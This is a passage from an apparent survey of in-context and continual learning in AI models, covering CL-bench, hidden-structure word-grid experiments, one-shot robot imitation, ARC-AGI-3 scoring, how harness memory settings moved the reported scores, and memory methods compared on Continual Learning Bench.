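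All-or-nothing grading suits some tasks better than others. A drone workflow that omits its airspace request is useless even if the rest is good, but a misnamed heading in a report is only a nuisance. CL-bench counts both as failures. About 35% of GPT-5.1's failed answers contained a formatting error, often along with a more serious one.

### Finding the relevant passage

*Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) traced the sources of about 17,500 requirements for answers in CL-bench and found that the task or context explicitly stated 72% of them. Another 21% followed from patterns for checking an answer, and only 0.4% had no basis in the task or context. Yet twelve methods for helping models work with such material performed only slightly better than putting the whole context in the prompt.

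Dou and colleagues sorted failed answers by type of error, and one answer could have several. GPT-5.1 ignored something in the context in 55% of its failures, and ByteDance's Doubao 1.6, one of the weakest models, did so in 66%. Misuse of the context varied little between models, appearing in 60% to 66% of failures. Better models are apparently better at noticing what a document contains, but when they fail, they are about as likely as weaker models to have misused it.

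Relevant information is harder to find in longer inputs, and every model with results broken down by length solved fewer tasks as inputs grew. Mai and Attia (2025) make the general point in *HELM Long Context* that a model that supports long inputs may not use them well. More reasoning helped GPT-5.1 a little, raising its score from 21.2% at low effort to 23.7% at high effort, but GPT-5.2 gained nothing or got worse in several areas.

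Models also seem to do worse when the material is disorganized. *CL-bench Life* (2026) replaces expert documents with group chats, personal archives and records of everyday behavior. Unlike a manual, a group chat has no headings or index, and a decision may consist of one person's "fine" forty messages after the proposal. Each of the benchmark's 405 tasks has about 13 criteria, fewer than in CL-bench, but the best of ten frontier models still solved only 19.3% of the tasks, and the average was 13.8%.

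*CLBench-V* extends the idea to figures, maps and web pages, with 3,443 items. The best of six models scored 0.28 out of 1 overall. One model was best at locating evidence and learning new knowledge, and another at applying new information, which is some reason to treat these as separate abilities.

### Knowing something and being able to use it

A model can also represent what its context means without being able to use it. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* tested this with ordinary, unrelated words placed on a hidden grid or line. For a grid, the model reads a long sequence of words in which each word is a neighbor of the one before it. The words' dictionary meanings don't help, so the model can infer their positions only from this sequence.

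The researchers looked inside four open-weight models, three sizes of Google's Gemma 3 and one OLMo 2, to see whether neighboring words acquired similar internal representations. One of their measures was

E = Σ A(i,j) × ‖h(i) − h(j)‖² / Σ ‖h(i) − h(j)‖²

where h(i) is the list of numbers that represents word i inside the model, averaged over its recent appearances, and A(i,j) is 1 if words i and j are neighbors and 0 otherwise. E is the share of all the squared distance between words that lies between neighbors. It generally fell as the walk went on, so the models were building something like a map.

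The models could use their internal map to continue the walk immediately. But when the walk was in the user's message and the models had to give the next word in their reply, performance dropped sharply, even though only a few formatting tokens separated the two and the map was just as good.

In a harder test, the model also had to learn a rule from examples given after the walk. It saw up to ten pairs of words in which the second word always lay in the same position relative to the first, such as two squares below it, and then had to complete a new pair. The open-weight models did best on the 4-by-4 grid, at about 40%. For the rule "one square down", picking any neighbor seen in the walk would score about 33% on that grid. When the researchers instead wrote out each word's coordinates, some models passed 75%. So the models could often learn the rule, but they lacked usable access to the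 map they had already built. That map was less distinct in their representations of the example pairs than in those of the walk.

The reasoning models, Gemini 2.5 and GPT-5, did better on lines, but their accuracy fell sharply on grids. The two Gemini models tested with the coordinates written out got nearly everything right. It isn't clear that the written reasoning explains the advantage, because removing it consistently hurt the larger Gemini model but sometimes helped the smaller one.

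These models date from 2024 and 2025. A walk through a grid of random words is like a server log or a year of emails, where the structure is real but unstated, and unlike a product manual, where the structure is explicit. Someone preparing material for a model would do well to write the structure down, for instance by adding a list of which team reports to which manager, even if the model could in principle work that out from the emails.

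### When the material contradicts training

Supplied material is most useful when a model's training would lead it to the wrong answer, but in those cases training also gives the strongest grounds for disregarding the material. On the Bayesian account, the model weighs a sentence in a manual as evidence against everything training made probable, and the weight it gives the sentence depends on how much it learned to rely on documents during training.

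CL-bench deliberately includes this kind of conflict in its altered histories and redefined terms. A model may answer wrongly because it missed the new definition, or because it read the definition but reverted to the old one. Better search helps only with the first problem. Asking the model to quote the definition before answering can help a user tell the two apart. Changing the definition and asking again also helps, because an answer that stays the same when it should change probably came from training.

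Models can also make the opposite error, letting a misreading of the context override correct knowledge from training. *V-ICAL Bench* (2026) tests agents that watch video demonstrations before acting. In one of its environments, CartPole, the player keeps a pole upright on a moving cart. Models with no demonstration could balance the pole using their general knowledge of physics, but some that had watched the video did worse because they misjudged the pole's angle.

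A model should not always defer to its context, because it would then copy typing errors and follow hazardous instructions as readily as good ones. S1, a robot model from the American company Skild AI, watched a video of a demonstrator dropping an egg too early and making a mess. It then did the same step with a controlled motion, following the goal of the demonstration rather than the exact movements. The same tendency that most people would call good judgment here could lead a robot to "correct" a step that looks clumsy but has a purpose, such as a pause that lets glue set.

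### Explanations and examples

A grammar book was a natural early test of what models learn from a text because it contains both rules and examples. In 2023 Tanzer and colleagues gave language models a grammar of Kalamang, a language of Indonesia with fewer than 200 speakers, and had them translate between Kalamang and English. The models translated surprisingly well, though not as well as a person who had studied the same material. In 2024 Aycock and colleagues separated the book's explanations from its translated example sentences and found that the examples accounted for nearly all of the benefit, which suggests that the models made little use of the explanations.

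Newer models in other settings benefit more from explanations. *V-ICAL Bench* tested four models with basic or detailed written rules, with and without video. The detailed rules, written by experts, described what was on the screen, how the task worked and which strategies to use. Without video, the detailed rules raised every model's score by 2.0 to 7.3 points. Video clearly helped when the rules were basic but made almost no difference when they were detailed.

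This suggests that demonstrations help roughly to the extent that they supply what the text leaves out. It doesn't refute Aycock and colleagues, since advice on how to play a game is easier to act on than an explanation of verb endings.

### Demonstrations for video models and robots

Models that produce images or video have had mixed success learning from demonstrations. *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners* reports that Google's Veo 3 can detect edges, edit images and segment objects without specific training in those tasks. But a model that does a task on request hasn't necessarily learned anything from its context. *Quo Vadis, Visual In-Context Learning?* (2026) found that most image models promoted as learning from examples just recognize which of their training tasks the example resembles and perform that one. Several had seen examples in only one layout during training,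 so they never had to work out how the example corresponded to the new image.

Video generators have more basic trouble using context. In *How Far Are Video Models from True Multimodal Reasoning?* (2026), the top models succeeded less than 10% of the time on the first turn of an interactive task and never on the second. Results improved but remained modest when a separate model first read the context and rewrote the instruction to state what the context implied. Models also did better on the word grids once something else had put the structure into words.

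Some physical skills are hard to put into words, so demonstrations should matter most for robots. In August 2026 two companies published results from models that learn a task from one demonstration with their weights fixed. Generalist AI's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* reports an average success rate of 59% on ten short tasks, such as opening a jar or taking money out of a wallet. Each demonstration is 3 to 12 seconds of sensor readings and movements, which go straight into the model's 30-second context. Given separate demonstrations of unzipping a pouch and taking money from it, the robot did one after the other, adding connecting movements that neither demonstration contained. A demonstration recorded in a simulator also worked on the real robot, although the model had never trained on simulated data.

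Generalist AI did not train the model specifically to learn this way. It chose the tasks without regard to what the training data contained, so some may have been fairly familiar. The company describes learning from a few seconds of data as closer to reminding the model of something it nearly knows.

Skild AI's *Introducing S1* makes a stronger claim about novelty. Its robot attempted to pot a plant, cook a pancake and make filter coffee after watching one video of a person doing each task. The company says these tasks, which can take up to ten minutes, were absent from training. The robot began its attempt at potting the plant 11 minutes after the recording started.

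Skild AI also trained two versions of a model on the same data, one instructed by video and the other by words. On familiar tasks and with little training data, words worked better, by 53% to 43%. On unfamiliar tasks, after 100,000 hours of data, video reached 66% and words 9%. These results are compatible with those of *V-ICAL Bench*, because a short instruction such as "pot the plant" omits nearly everything that the benchmark's detailed rules would have included.

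The 66% is the average success rate per step, and people repaired failures so that the robot could attempt the remaining steps. This is almost the reverse of CL-bench's convention. If steps succeeded independently and nobody helped, a robot with a 66% success rate per step would finish a ten-step task 1.6% of the time. S1 often retries a failed step, so its actual completion rate should be higher, but surely still well below 66%.

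The robot could also adapt a demonstration within limits. When the video showed a watering can and only a cup of water was available, S1 used the cup. In a test on a familiar task, moving or replacing the objects had little effect on performance. Performance fell significantly when the new layout forced the robot to do half the actions with its other arm, because it could no longer follow the plan in the demonstration.

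A third system, *RoboTTT* (2026), can also imitate a person after one video, but it uses test-time training, so its weights aren't fixed. Keeping the weights fixed may matter less for robots than for language models, because small updates are so effective. Generalist AI's model improved from 59% to 83% after ten small training steps on five minutes of data per task, which changed its weights by less than 0.15%. Skild AI found that one video in context worked about as well as further training on 380 demonstrations, but that training on 2,000 did better, reaching 86%. The video is plainly the better choice for a job that a robot will do once, but collecting the data is probably still worthwhile for one it will repeat all year.

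## Working out unknown rules by trial and error

Without instructions or a demonstration, a system has to find out how something works by trying it. The main test of this ability is ARC-AGI-3, a collection of 135 small computer games that the ARC Prize Foundation released without instructions in March 2026. The best AI models scored below 1% that month. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100%.

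Part of this rise came from training new models, and part came from letting models keep more of their history and reasoning in context while they played, which required no training. Some tests changed only the model and others changed only how much it kept in context, so comparing them gives a rough estimate of how much each contributed.

### The games

Each game takes place on a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colors. A player can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell, though a game may offer only some of these. The picture changes only when the player acts. Nobody tells the player what the keys do, what the colored shapes are or how to win. The prompt for AI models is five sentences long and gives no goal except winning.

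*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation's paper on the test, describes how its designers tried to keep the games new. They relied only on basic knowledge, such as that objects persist, that one thing can be inside another, and that some things act on purpose. They left out letters, numbers and conventions like green meaning "go". They also checked whether one program could solve two games and be at least 50% shorter than two separate programs, which would mean the games were probably too similar.

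An ARC-AGI-3 game has several levels. The first is an easy tutorial that a player may pass by luck, and later levels combine what the earlier ones taught. The layout, the objects and the winning condition can all change between levels. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) points out that the agent therefore has to decide which of its lessons are rules of the whole game and which applied only to the level it just finished.

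Anyone can play 25 of the games. ARC Prize uses another 55, the semi-private set, to test commercial models. This carries some risk of a leak because the games are sent to the companies' servers. It reserves the remaining 55 for a competition. The hidden games are harder than the public ones and deliberately different from them. A score on the public set means little by itself. To show this, ARC Prize released a program that gets 100% on that set by replaying human moves.

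### How the scoring works

The score depends on how many actions a player needs, compared with people who were also seeing the game for the first time. If a person needs h actions for a level and the agent needs a, then

level score = min(1.15, (h/a)²)

(The formula printed in the paper applies the cap before squaring, which would allow 132%, but the paper's text gives a maximum of 115%. *Memento 3* (2026), which describes an agent for these games, uses the version above.)

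The score for a game is a weighted average over its levels, in which level 1 has a weight of 1, level 2 a weight of 2, and so on. Suppose people need 10, 20 and 30 actions for the first three levels of a five-level game. An agent takes 10, 40 and 60, then gets stuck on the fourth level. It scores 100%, 25% and 25% on the levels it finished, and its score for the game is

(1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 0.25) / (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5) = 2.25/15 = 15%

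If it had matched people on all three levels, it would have scored 40%. A separate cap stops an agent from making up for unfinished levels by being very quick on the others.

The test counts only actions inside the game. A model can reason for an hour, or simulate a thousand moves in code, before making a move, and only that move counts. The test therefore measures how much experience a system needs, which is reasonable, but it gives little information about how much computation the system uses to make up for having less experience.

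ARC Prize states that humans can solve 100% of the games. It had ten members of the public try each game and kept only those that at least two finished. The 100% figure therefore results from how ARC Prize selected the games, and a game that eight of the ten people failed to finish still counts as solvable by humans.

OpenAI estimated from ARC Prize's gameplay logs that the average tester scored 48%. The two figures are compatible. If four people finish a five-level game at the baseline pace and six give up after two levels, the four score 100% and the six at most 20%, so the average is at most 52% for a game that humans "can solve". The baseline for each level is also roughly the median among the people who completed that level, so it excludes everyone who gave up before then. A model that scored 48% would be about as good as the average tester, and one that scored 100% would beat nearly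 all of them.

### From below 1% to 100%

The table shows ARC Prize's results on hidden games with two harnesses. The standard harness carries forward only the notes that a model saves. The other, called the Provider Adapter, preserves the model's reasoning between moves and compacts the history when it gets long.

| Reported | Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
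| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | – |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| December 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The September scores come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The December scores come from Faisal (2026), *ARC Prize 2026*, except the second figure for Fable 5.2, which comes from ARC Prize's *Results* page. That page matches the adapter scores for the other two December models, so its figure for Fable is probably an adapter score too. Claude Opus 5 came out between Sol and Astra, and NVIDIA (2026) gives its baseline as 30%.

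TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that the comparison that spread in September, Astra's 99.9% against Sol's 7.8%, was misleading because Astra had used the adapter and Sol had not. It made it look as though one new model had gained 92 points. TNW admits that its own launch coverage made the same comparison.

Doing well on static puzzles evidently isn't enough to do well on ARC-AGI-3. In the earlier tests in the series, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, the player sees a few examples of a hidden rule and has to apply it to a new grid. In ARC-AGI-3, the player has to produce the examples by choosing informative actions, and also has to work out the goal. In November, Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2, but 2.6% on ARC-AGI-3. Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 89%, 61.3% and 2.8%.

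### How GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 failed

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* draws on 160 replays and reasoning traces from public games. Coding agents compared each model's reasoning with a strategy known to work, and people checked the findings. Three kinds of failure were common.

The most common failure was identifying what an action does without working out what it is for. In the game cd82, the player has to turn a container and dip it in paint to reproduce a target picture. By the fourth step, Opus 4.7 had identified which key rotated the container, and by the sixth it had seen another key apply the paint. It never combined the two into a plan, and it scored 0%.

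The models also mistook new games for old ones. GPT-5.5 treated ls20, a game about combinations of keys, as Breakout, in which a paddle bounces a ball against bricks. It used its actions to test features of Breakout that ls20 does not have, and it also scored 0%. Small models made a similar mistake with unfamiliar functions.

Sometimes a model won a level despite misunderstanding its rules. Opus 4.7 cleared the first level of ka59 in 37 actions on the mistaken theory that a click teleported the character it was controlling. The second level required matching shapes and pushing them, but Opus clicked on each target to "fill" it. It never recovered, and finished with about 2%. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* reports the same failure in a different agent, which won the first level of a game called wa30 on the theory that boxes could be pushed, then lost the second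 by relying on that theory.

Probability theory explains why a win can provide so little information about the rules. These games are deterministic, so the same action in the same state always has the same result. In the Bayesian formula, P(D | r) is then 1 if the candidate rule r predicts everything that has happened and 0 if it has got anything wrong. As *Memento 3* notes, one failed prediction eliminates a candidate, and the surviving ones keep the same odds relative to one another.

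Suppose a player of ka59 thinks there is a 60% chance that clicking teleports the character, a 30% chance that it switches to another character and a 10% chance that it fills a target. A click that rules out teleporting raises the other two to 75% and 25%. But an action that would have the same result under all three theories leaves the odds unchanged, even if it wins the level. To learn quickly, a player has to look for actions whose results would differ between the theories, which Opus had little reason to do once it was winning.

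The two models failed in different ways. Opus 4.7 tended to commit to a false theory and pursue it aggressively. GPT-5.5 considered more possibilities and was more likely to mention the right one, but then failed to act on it. In ar25, a game about reflections, GPT-5.5 identified the mirror effect and then considered Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi.

This comparison calls for some caution. GPT-5.5 didn't return its reasoning in the default test, so ARC Prize ran it again in a mode designed to make it describe its thinking. A model that keeps reopening settled questions may also have forgotten that it settled them, and OpenAI soon found evidence that the harness was causing a similar problem in its next model.

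### Writing down the rules

GPT-6 Astra kept much better notes. In the standard harness, a model has almost nothing but its notes to work from. Astra compressed each game into a shorthand it invented as it played. For one game, it recorded the lengths of several colored mechanisms and then wrote a plan such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where 8 and 10 are color codes. Other notes matched each operation to the coordinates of the button that performed it. In wa30, Astra kept a turn counter and recorded the player's position, the direction the player faced and whether the player was carrying anything.

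ARC Prize had seen similar notes from other models, but considered Astra's unusually precise and dense. Such notes are easier to test than a description in English. A rule that gives a length and a coordinate makes a prediction that can be checked against the next frame, while "The long arm seems to control the block" fits almost anything that might happen next.

When given a sandbox for running code, Astra also wrote programs. For tu93, a maze with guards, it started with a program for finding routes, then added one for combat and one for moving patrols. Another program compared predictions with what happened. ARC Prize cautions that this setup measures the model and its tools together, whereas the human testers had neither code nor a scratch pad.

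Some harnesses build in this method. Zeng, Wang and colleagues, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, have a model decide which parts of the grid are objects, write the game's rules as a program, test the program against the record of play, and use it to plan. Without any change to the weights, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.4% on the public games this way, and a combination of Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 scored 99%. The researchers reran games that scored below 80% with a stronger model or setting and kept the better result, which raised the scores somewhat.

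With the adapter and maximum reasoning, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of the levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize found that once a frontier model understands a game, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person. It had expected AI systems to need more exploration than people even when they won. Because scores are capped, the scoring can no longer register much further improvement. Without the cap, an agent that finishes a level in half as many actions as the human baseline would score 400%.

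Astra was less cost-efficient than the human testers. Its 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 semi-private games. ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed.

### The same weights with a better memory

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) gives the clearest measurement of what context contributes. GPT-5.6 Sol had already solved a long-standing problem in mathematics and completed a Pokémon game, so OpenAI was surprised that it did so badly on simple puzzle games. Its researchers read the logs and found two likely causes in the benchmark's official harness.

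After every move, the harness discarded Sol's private reasoning. Sol could still see its past moves and the short notes it had written beside them, but it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also began deleting the oldest messages. A frame contains 4,096 cells, so a history consisting mostly of frames would hold about 40 of them, fewer than some levels need.

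OpenAI changed both settings, keeping the reasoning and replacing deletion with compaction. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while its output fell to about a sixth of its previous level. It spent less time thinking before each move because it no longer had to start over. The weights were the same in both runs, so the 25-point gain came from context alone.

OpenAI had an interest in the outcome, and it chose the settings it sells. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that its official scores use one standard set-up, without any provider's special settings, so that comparisons are fair. The Decoder also describes a dispute over whether the older interface that ARC Prize used put Sol at a disadvantage against Claude. A standard set-up is the right way to rank models, but a test in which Sol keeps its memory better shows customers what it can do, since that is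 how the product works.

ARC Prize now reports results for both harnesses, and its own tests of Astra support OpenAI's argument. At maximum reasoning, the adapter raised Astra's score from 62.7% to 98.6%. On games Astra solved under both harnesses, the adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens and were about 3.7 times as fast.

In the standard harness, Astra's score fell to 38.6% at medium reasoning effort and 17.5% at low effort, but rose to 35.2% with reasoning turned off. This may be because a model without private reasoning does more of its thinking in its visible reply, which the standard harness carries forward. With the adapter, Astra scored at least 96.7% at every setting, including with reasoning off. If Astra had no private reasoning to preserve with reasoning off, most of the adapter's benefit in that case must have come from how it handled the rest of the history.

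A custom harness can add knowledge of the task as well as memory. Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness, 38.3% with OpenAI's two settings, and 95.4% with the harness of Zeng and colleagues, but the last gain also reflects what the designers knew about how to approach such games. ARC Prize found early on that this kind of help can be narrow. Researchers at Duke University built a harness around three public games, and testers then ran it with Claude Opus 4.6 on games the researchers hadn't seen. The score rose from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another. OpenAI's settings keep the reasoning and summarise the history, which requires no knowledge of the game, so OpenAI's test is better evidence of what context contributes.

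### A competition entry that learned through files

The ARC Prize competition limits how much a system can rely on scale. Entries have nine hours to play all the hidden games, on a single graphics processor and without internet access. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) notes that performance under these limits depends partly on how much history fits in the processor's memory.

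*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 75.56 on the competition's public leaderboard, which is based on hidden games. The agent runs on Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open-source language model that Frieder's team compressed to fit the hardware. It tests its ideas about a game in short batches of actions. It saves confirmed rules, rejected ideas and reusable scripts to files, which it can consult after its context fills up and restarts.

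The list of ruled-out ideas is probably useful. In a deterministic game, an idea that has failed once stays wrong, at least on that level, and an agent that forgets the failure will repeat the same experiment.

The system does not train any weights on the test games, so it learns about each game only through context and files. However, one of the submissions that Frieder's team selected switched after six hours to weights that the team had trained beforehand with reinforcement learning, which strengthens behavior that led to success. The team had built tools to record the agent's past runs for such training. This training could improve how the agent explored and took notes, but the agent still had to learn the rules of each new game by playing it.

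Another entry did update its weights during play. *How Many Exposures Does a World Model Need?* (2026) used a small model that predicts what an action will do and helps an explorer choose its next move. The table shows how often each version cleared the first level of a game it had not been trained on.

| Version | After 380 actions | After 1,000 actions |
|---|---|---|
| Explorer alone | 13% | 32% |
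| With the predictive model, weights frozen | 19% | 34% |
| With the predictive model, weights updated after each action | 40% | 46% |

The frozen model hardly helped, while updating the weights more than doubled the success rate within 380 actions, about as many as the competition's time limit allowed per game. The advantage of updating shrank with more time, since an explorer that can try 1,000 actions has less need for a good prediction about each one. Keeping weights fixed is therefore a handicap for a model of this kind. A large language model differs because it can write down what a key does, read the note later and act on it.

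Tufa Labs won the competition with 72.56%, according to Faisal, and nobody claimed the $700,000 grand prize. Fox and colleagues won first place among the papers. They give a model the complete record of its observations and actions, which it can search with code.

### What new training contributed

Comparing scores in the same harness shows how much companies gained by building new models. In the standard harness, the score on semi-private games rose from 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra. Neither model could keep its private reasoning, so better memory in the harness can't explain the 55-point gain. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* attributes the new model to work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment.

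The difference between Sol and Astra is at least as large when both can keep their reasoning. Sol scored 38.3% on the public games, and Astra scored 98.6% on the semi-private ones at maximum effort. The semi-private games are harder, so Sol would presumably have scored lower on them, which would put the gain from new training at 60 points or more.

The two causes also reinforce each other, since retraining had made Astra better at adapting without further retraining. OpenAI's settings closed about 29% of the gap between Sol's score and 100%, while the adapter closed about 96% of Astra's. The sets of games differ, so the comparison is rough, but it makes sense that a record of past play helps more when a model draws better conclusions from it.

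No outsider knows how much of that training resembled the test. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper describes how a developer could have a model invent many similar tasks, solve them, check the solutions and train on the reasoning that worked. It suggests that something like this happened, deliberately or not, with the two earlier tests. When ARC Prize was checking the ARC-AGI-2 score of Google's Gemini 3, the model referred to the test's colors by their correct names, although the prompt gave it only numbers and never mentioned ARC.

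Testing a model on hidden games prevents it from relying on remembered answers, but it may still have practised on many similar games. By May, people and AI systems had played ARC-AGI-3 more than a million times, so there was plenty of material for such practice. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all achieved high scores within about ten weeks, which could mean that general ability had reached the necessary level at all three or that all three had trained on interactive puzzles.

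Practice of this kind would not make the scores worthless. Astra still had to discover what the keys did in each hidden game, which it could not have learned by practising on other games. Similarly, in experiments by Goddard and colleagues, small models learned functions far from their training only after that training had covered a wide enough range. But if Astra had played thousands of similar games, it was applying a familiar way of investigating to unfamiliar rules. That is less impressive than investigating an entirely new kind of problem, and a deployed system may need to do either.

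### From small games to open-ended work

ARC Prize doesn't regard Astra's result as proof of human-level general intelligence. It notes that the games have fixed mechanics and definite goals, and do not represent the complexity of the real world. It is already planning a successor.

The games are unusually well suited to learning by trial and error because they are deterministic, so a single observation can refute a theory. A sales team that changes its pitch and loses a customer learns much less, because the customer might have left anyway. The poker task described earlier has the same difficulty. One hand reveals little about an opponent's policy, so an agent has to judge when it has seen enough hands.

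The games also give reliable feedback, because a level ends when, and only when, the player has met the winning condition. An agent that writes a flawed market analysis may get no reaction, or praise from a manager who hasn't spotted the mistake. Like Opus 4.7 after the first level of ka59, it would then have a success that doesn't confirm its understanding, but it would have no second level to reveal the problem.

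Mistakes also do little harm in these games. A player who gets stuck can restart the level and loses only some of the score, whereas someone who deletes a customer's records while testing what a button does can't undo the mistake by restarting. How an agent should explore therefore depends on whether its mistakes can be undone, because the quickest way to discover a rule may be to try the action that would do the most damage if a theory were wrong. ARC Prize treats a low number of actions as a sign of low risk, but in most workplaces risk depends more on how much harm each action could do than on the number of actions.

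Somebody has made sure that ordinary people can solve every game within about 20 minutes, using a handful of controls. But an engineer looking for the cause of an intermittent fault doesn't know whether the available tools can reach it.

There is still some reason to expect the skill to carry over from games to work. In May, ARC Prize argued that agents dealing with unfamiliar websites and internal tools would often fail in the same ways that GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 had failed in the games. If so, a model that has stopped making those mistakes in games should make fewer of them at work. OpenAI also points to a demonstration in which GPT-5.6 Sol won a randomised challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a commercial card game released after the model's training data ended. The game involves chance, but the effects of its cards are written on them in English, and its predecessor was famous.

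The history of the scores suggests caution in interpreting both low and high ones. Sol was solving open problems in mathematics when its official score was 7.8%, so a low score was poor evidence that a model couldn't handle new problems elsewhere. A high score calls for similar caution. It is probably a good guide to jobs where the agent can run an experiment and get a quick, reliable answer, which includes a lot of programming because tests give a clear pass or fail.

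In other jobs, an agent has to think of running experiments itself. A player with a wrong theory in ARC-AGI-3 eventually gets stuck, but an agent that mistakes cents for dollars in the office products database can keep answering questions without running into a problem.

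## Keeping lessons from one task to the next

An agent can reuse what it has learned about a database if its harness keeps the whole record of earlier work in the context, or saves notes, searchable memories or a summary. Each method loses information in a different way.

### What each kind of memory loses

Keeping the full history is the simplest method. Every query, result and answer stays in the context, so nothing disappears until the context is full. But the model processes everything again at each step, so the amount of computation grows quickly. If every question adds 5,000 tokens, the record is 200,000 tokens long after 40 questions, and a model that reads it only once per question will have processed 4.1 million. Companies that sell access to models reduce this computation by saving their intermediate calculations for text that hasn't changed. A full history also keeps the wrong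 guesses beside the right ones, and the model has to tell them apart. Mai and Attia note that earlier long-context models failed even at finding a planted fact in a long text.

Notes are much shorter. The agent writes down what it expects to need, and the harness shows it the notes at the start of the next step. But the agent has to choose what to write before it sees the later questions, and a note usually leaves out the evidence behind it. If the agent misread the data and wrote "all prices are in cents", it later has nothing to check the note against.

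A retrieval system stores many short memories outside the context and fetches the ones that most resemble the current task. The store can grow almost without limit, but a search can miss a relevant memory. For example, a question about the cheapest headphones may not look much like a memory about a column called prc. Saving too freely also fills the store with duplicates and contradictions, which, according to *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026), interfere with each other when the harness retrieves memories and builds the prompt.

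A summary produced by compaction might keep "prices are in cents" but drop "in electronics only". That qualification is lost unless the harness has saved the original. InfoQ's *Context Language Models* (2026) describes an alternative from researchers at Meta, MIT and the University of Washington, in which the model edits its own context instead of following preset rules for summarizing and retrieval. The researchers report substantial gains in performance and efficiency, though the model still has to predict what it will need later.

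### Six sequences with something to discover

Continual Learning Bench, the source of the office products database, compares these methods on 301 problems in six sequences. The problems in each sequence share a hidden structure that an agent can discover as it works through them.

| Sequence | Problems | What an agent can discover | What earns reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database questions | 40 | Table names, units and other quirks | Correct answers with few queries |
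| Software bugs | 19 | The layout and test commands of two code repositories | Working fixes in few steps |
| Radio monitoring | 90 | Which channels have transmitters, including silent ones | Overlap with the true map of channels |
| Patient survival | 20 | What affects survival from a fictional disease | Estimates better than a study's overall average |
| Poker | 120 | The fixed policies of three opponents | Profit |
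| Furniture sales | 12 | Growth rates by product and city | Accurate forecasts |

Asawa and colleagues designed the sequences so that a model couldn't know their structure from training. Otherwise, a stronger model would score better without learning anything during the sequence. Two or three specialists reviewed each sequence for realism and checked that experience would help.

In the radio sequence, for example, a transmitter can stay silent for many scans. An agent that sees only the current scan will report the transmitter's channel as free, while one that remembers earlier scans can keep the transmitter on the map. In the furniture sequence, the agent gets one store's sales for the past year and has to forecast demand for all three stores. The company's data warehouse discards older records, but an agent that saved them has several years of data by the fourth forecast.

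Each system does the problems in two ways. In the stateful run it carries its experience from one problem to the next, and in the stateless run it starts fresh every time. The gain from experience is the difference in reward, as a share of the room for improvement:

normalized gain = (stateful reward − stateless reward) / (maximum reward − stateless reward)

If a system scores 0.40 out of 1.0 when it starts fresh and 0.55 with its experience, its gain is 0.15/0.60, or 25%. The same improvement from 0.80 to 0.95 would be a gain of 75%, because the system could have improved by only 0.20.

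On the database questions, Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4.6 earned 8.2 points out of 40 when it started fresh each time and 22.05 with experience, the highest reward of any system on this sequence. The increase closed 43.6% of the gap to a perfect score. Many of the runs without experience earned no points on a question, so much of the benefit of experience came from avoiding complete failures.

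A system can also show a large gain because it started from a very low score. On the survival studies, Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad had the largest gain of the twelve systems but the lowest reward. Its total rose from −1.58 to −0.78, still below the zero it would have earned by answering with the study's overall average for every group of patients. Asawa and colleagues therefore also report each system's reward against a common baseline, the stateless score of GPT-5.4.

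### Full history against memory systems

The table gives the gain for all twelve systems, averaged over the six sequences. The leaderboard figures come from the public page that Asawa and colleagues maintain, as of late November 2026, and differ somewhat from the paper's. ACE keeps a "playbook" of lessons and updates it after every problem. Mem0 extracts memories automatically and, in these tests, fetched the ten most relevant at each step.

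| How the system keeps experience | Model | Gain in the paper | Gain on the leaderboard | Cost of one run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | 24.1% | $30 |
| Claude Code, with compaction | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% | 24.1% | $39 |
| Retrieved memories (Mem0) | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% | 22.4% | $18 |
| Full history | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | 18.9% | $18 |
| Full history | Claude Opus 4.7 | 19.5% | 19.5% | $50 |
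| Notes | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% | 18.2% | $32 |
| Full history | Gemini 3 Flash | 16.4% | 15.5% | $8 |
| Codex, with compaction | GPT-5.4 | 14.6% | 12.0% | $27 |
| Notes | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9.4% | 8.1% | $13 |
| Playbook (ACE) | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% | 7.7% | $63 |
| Notes | GPT-5.4 | 7.8% | 15.6% | $14 |
| Full history | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.2% | 3.6% | $15 |

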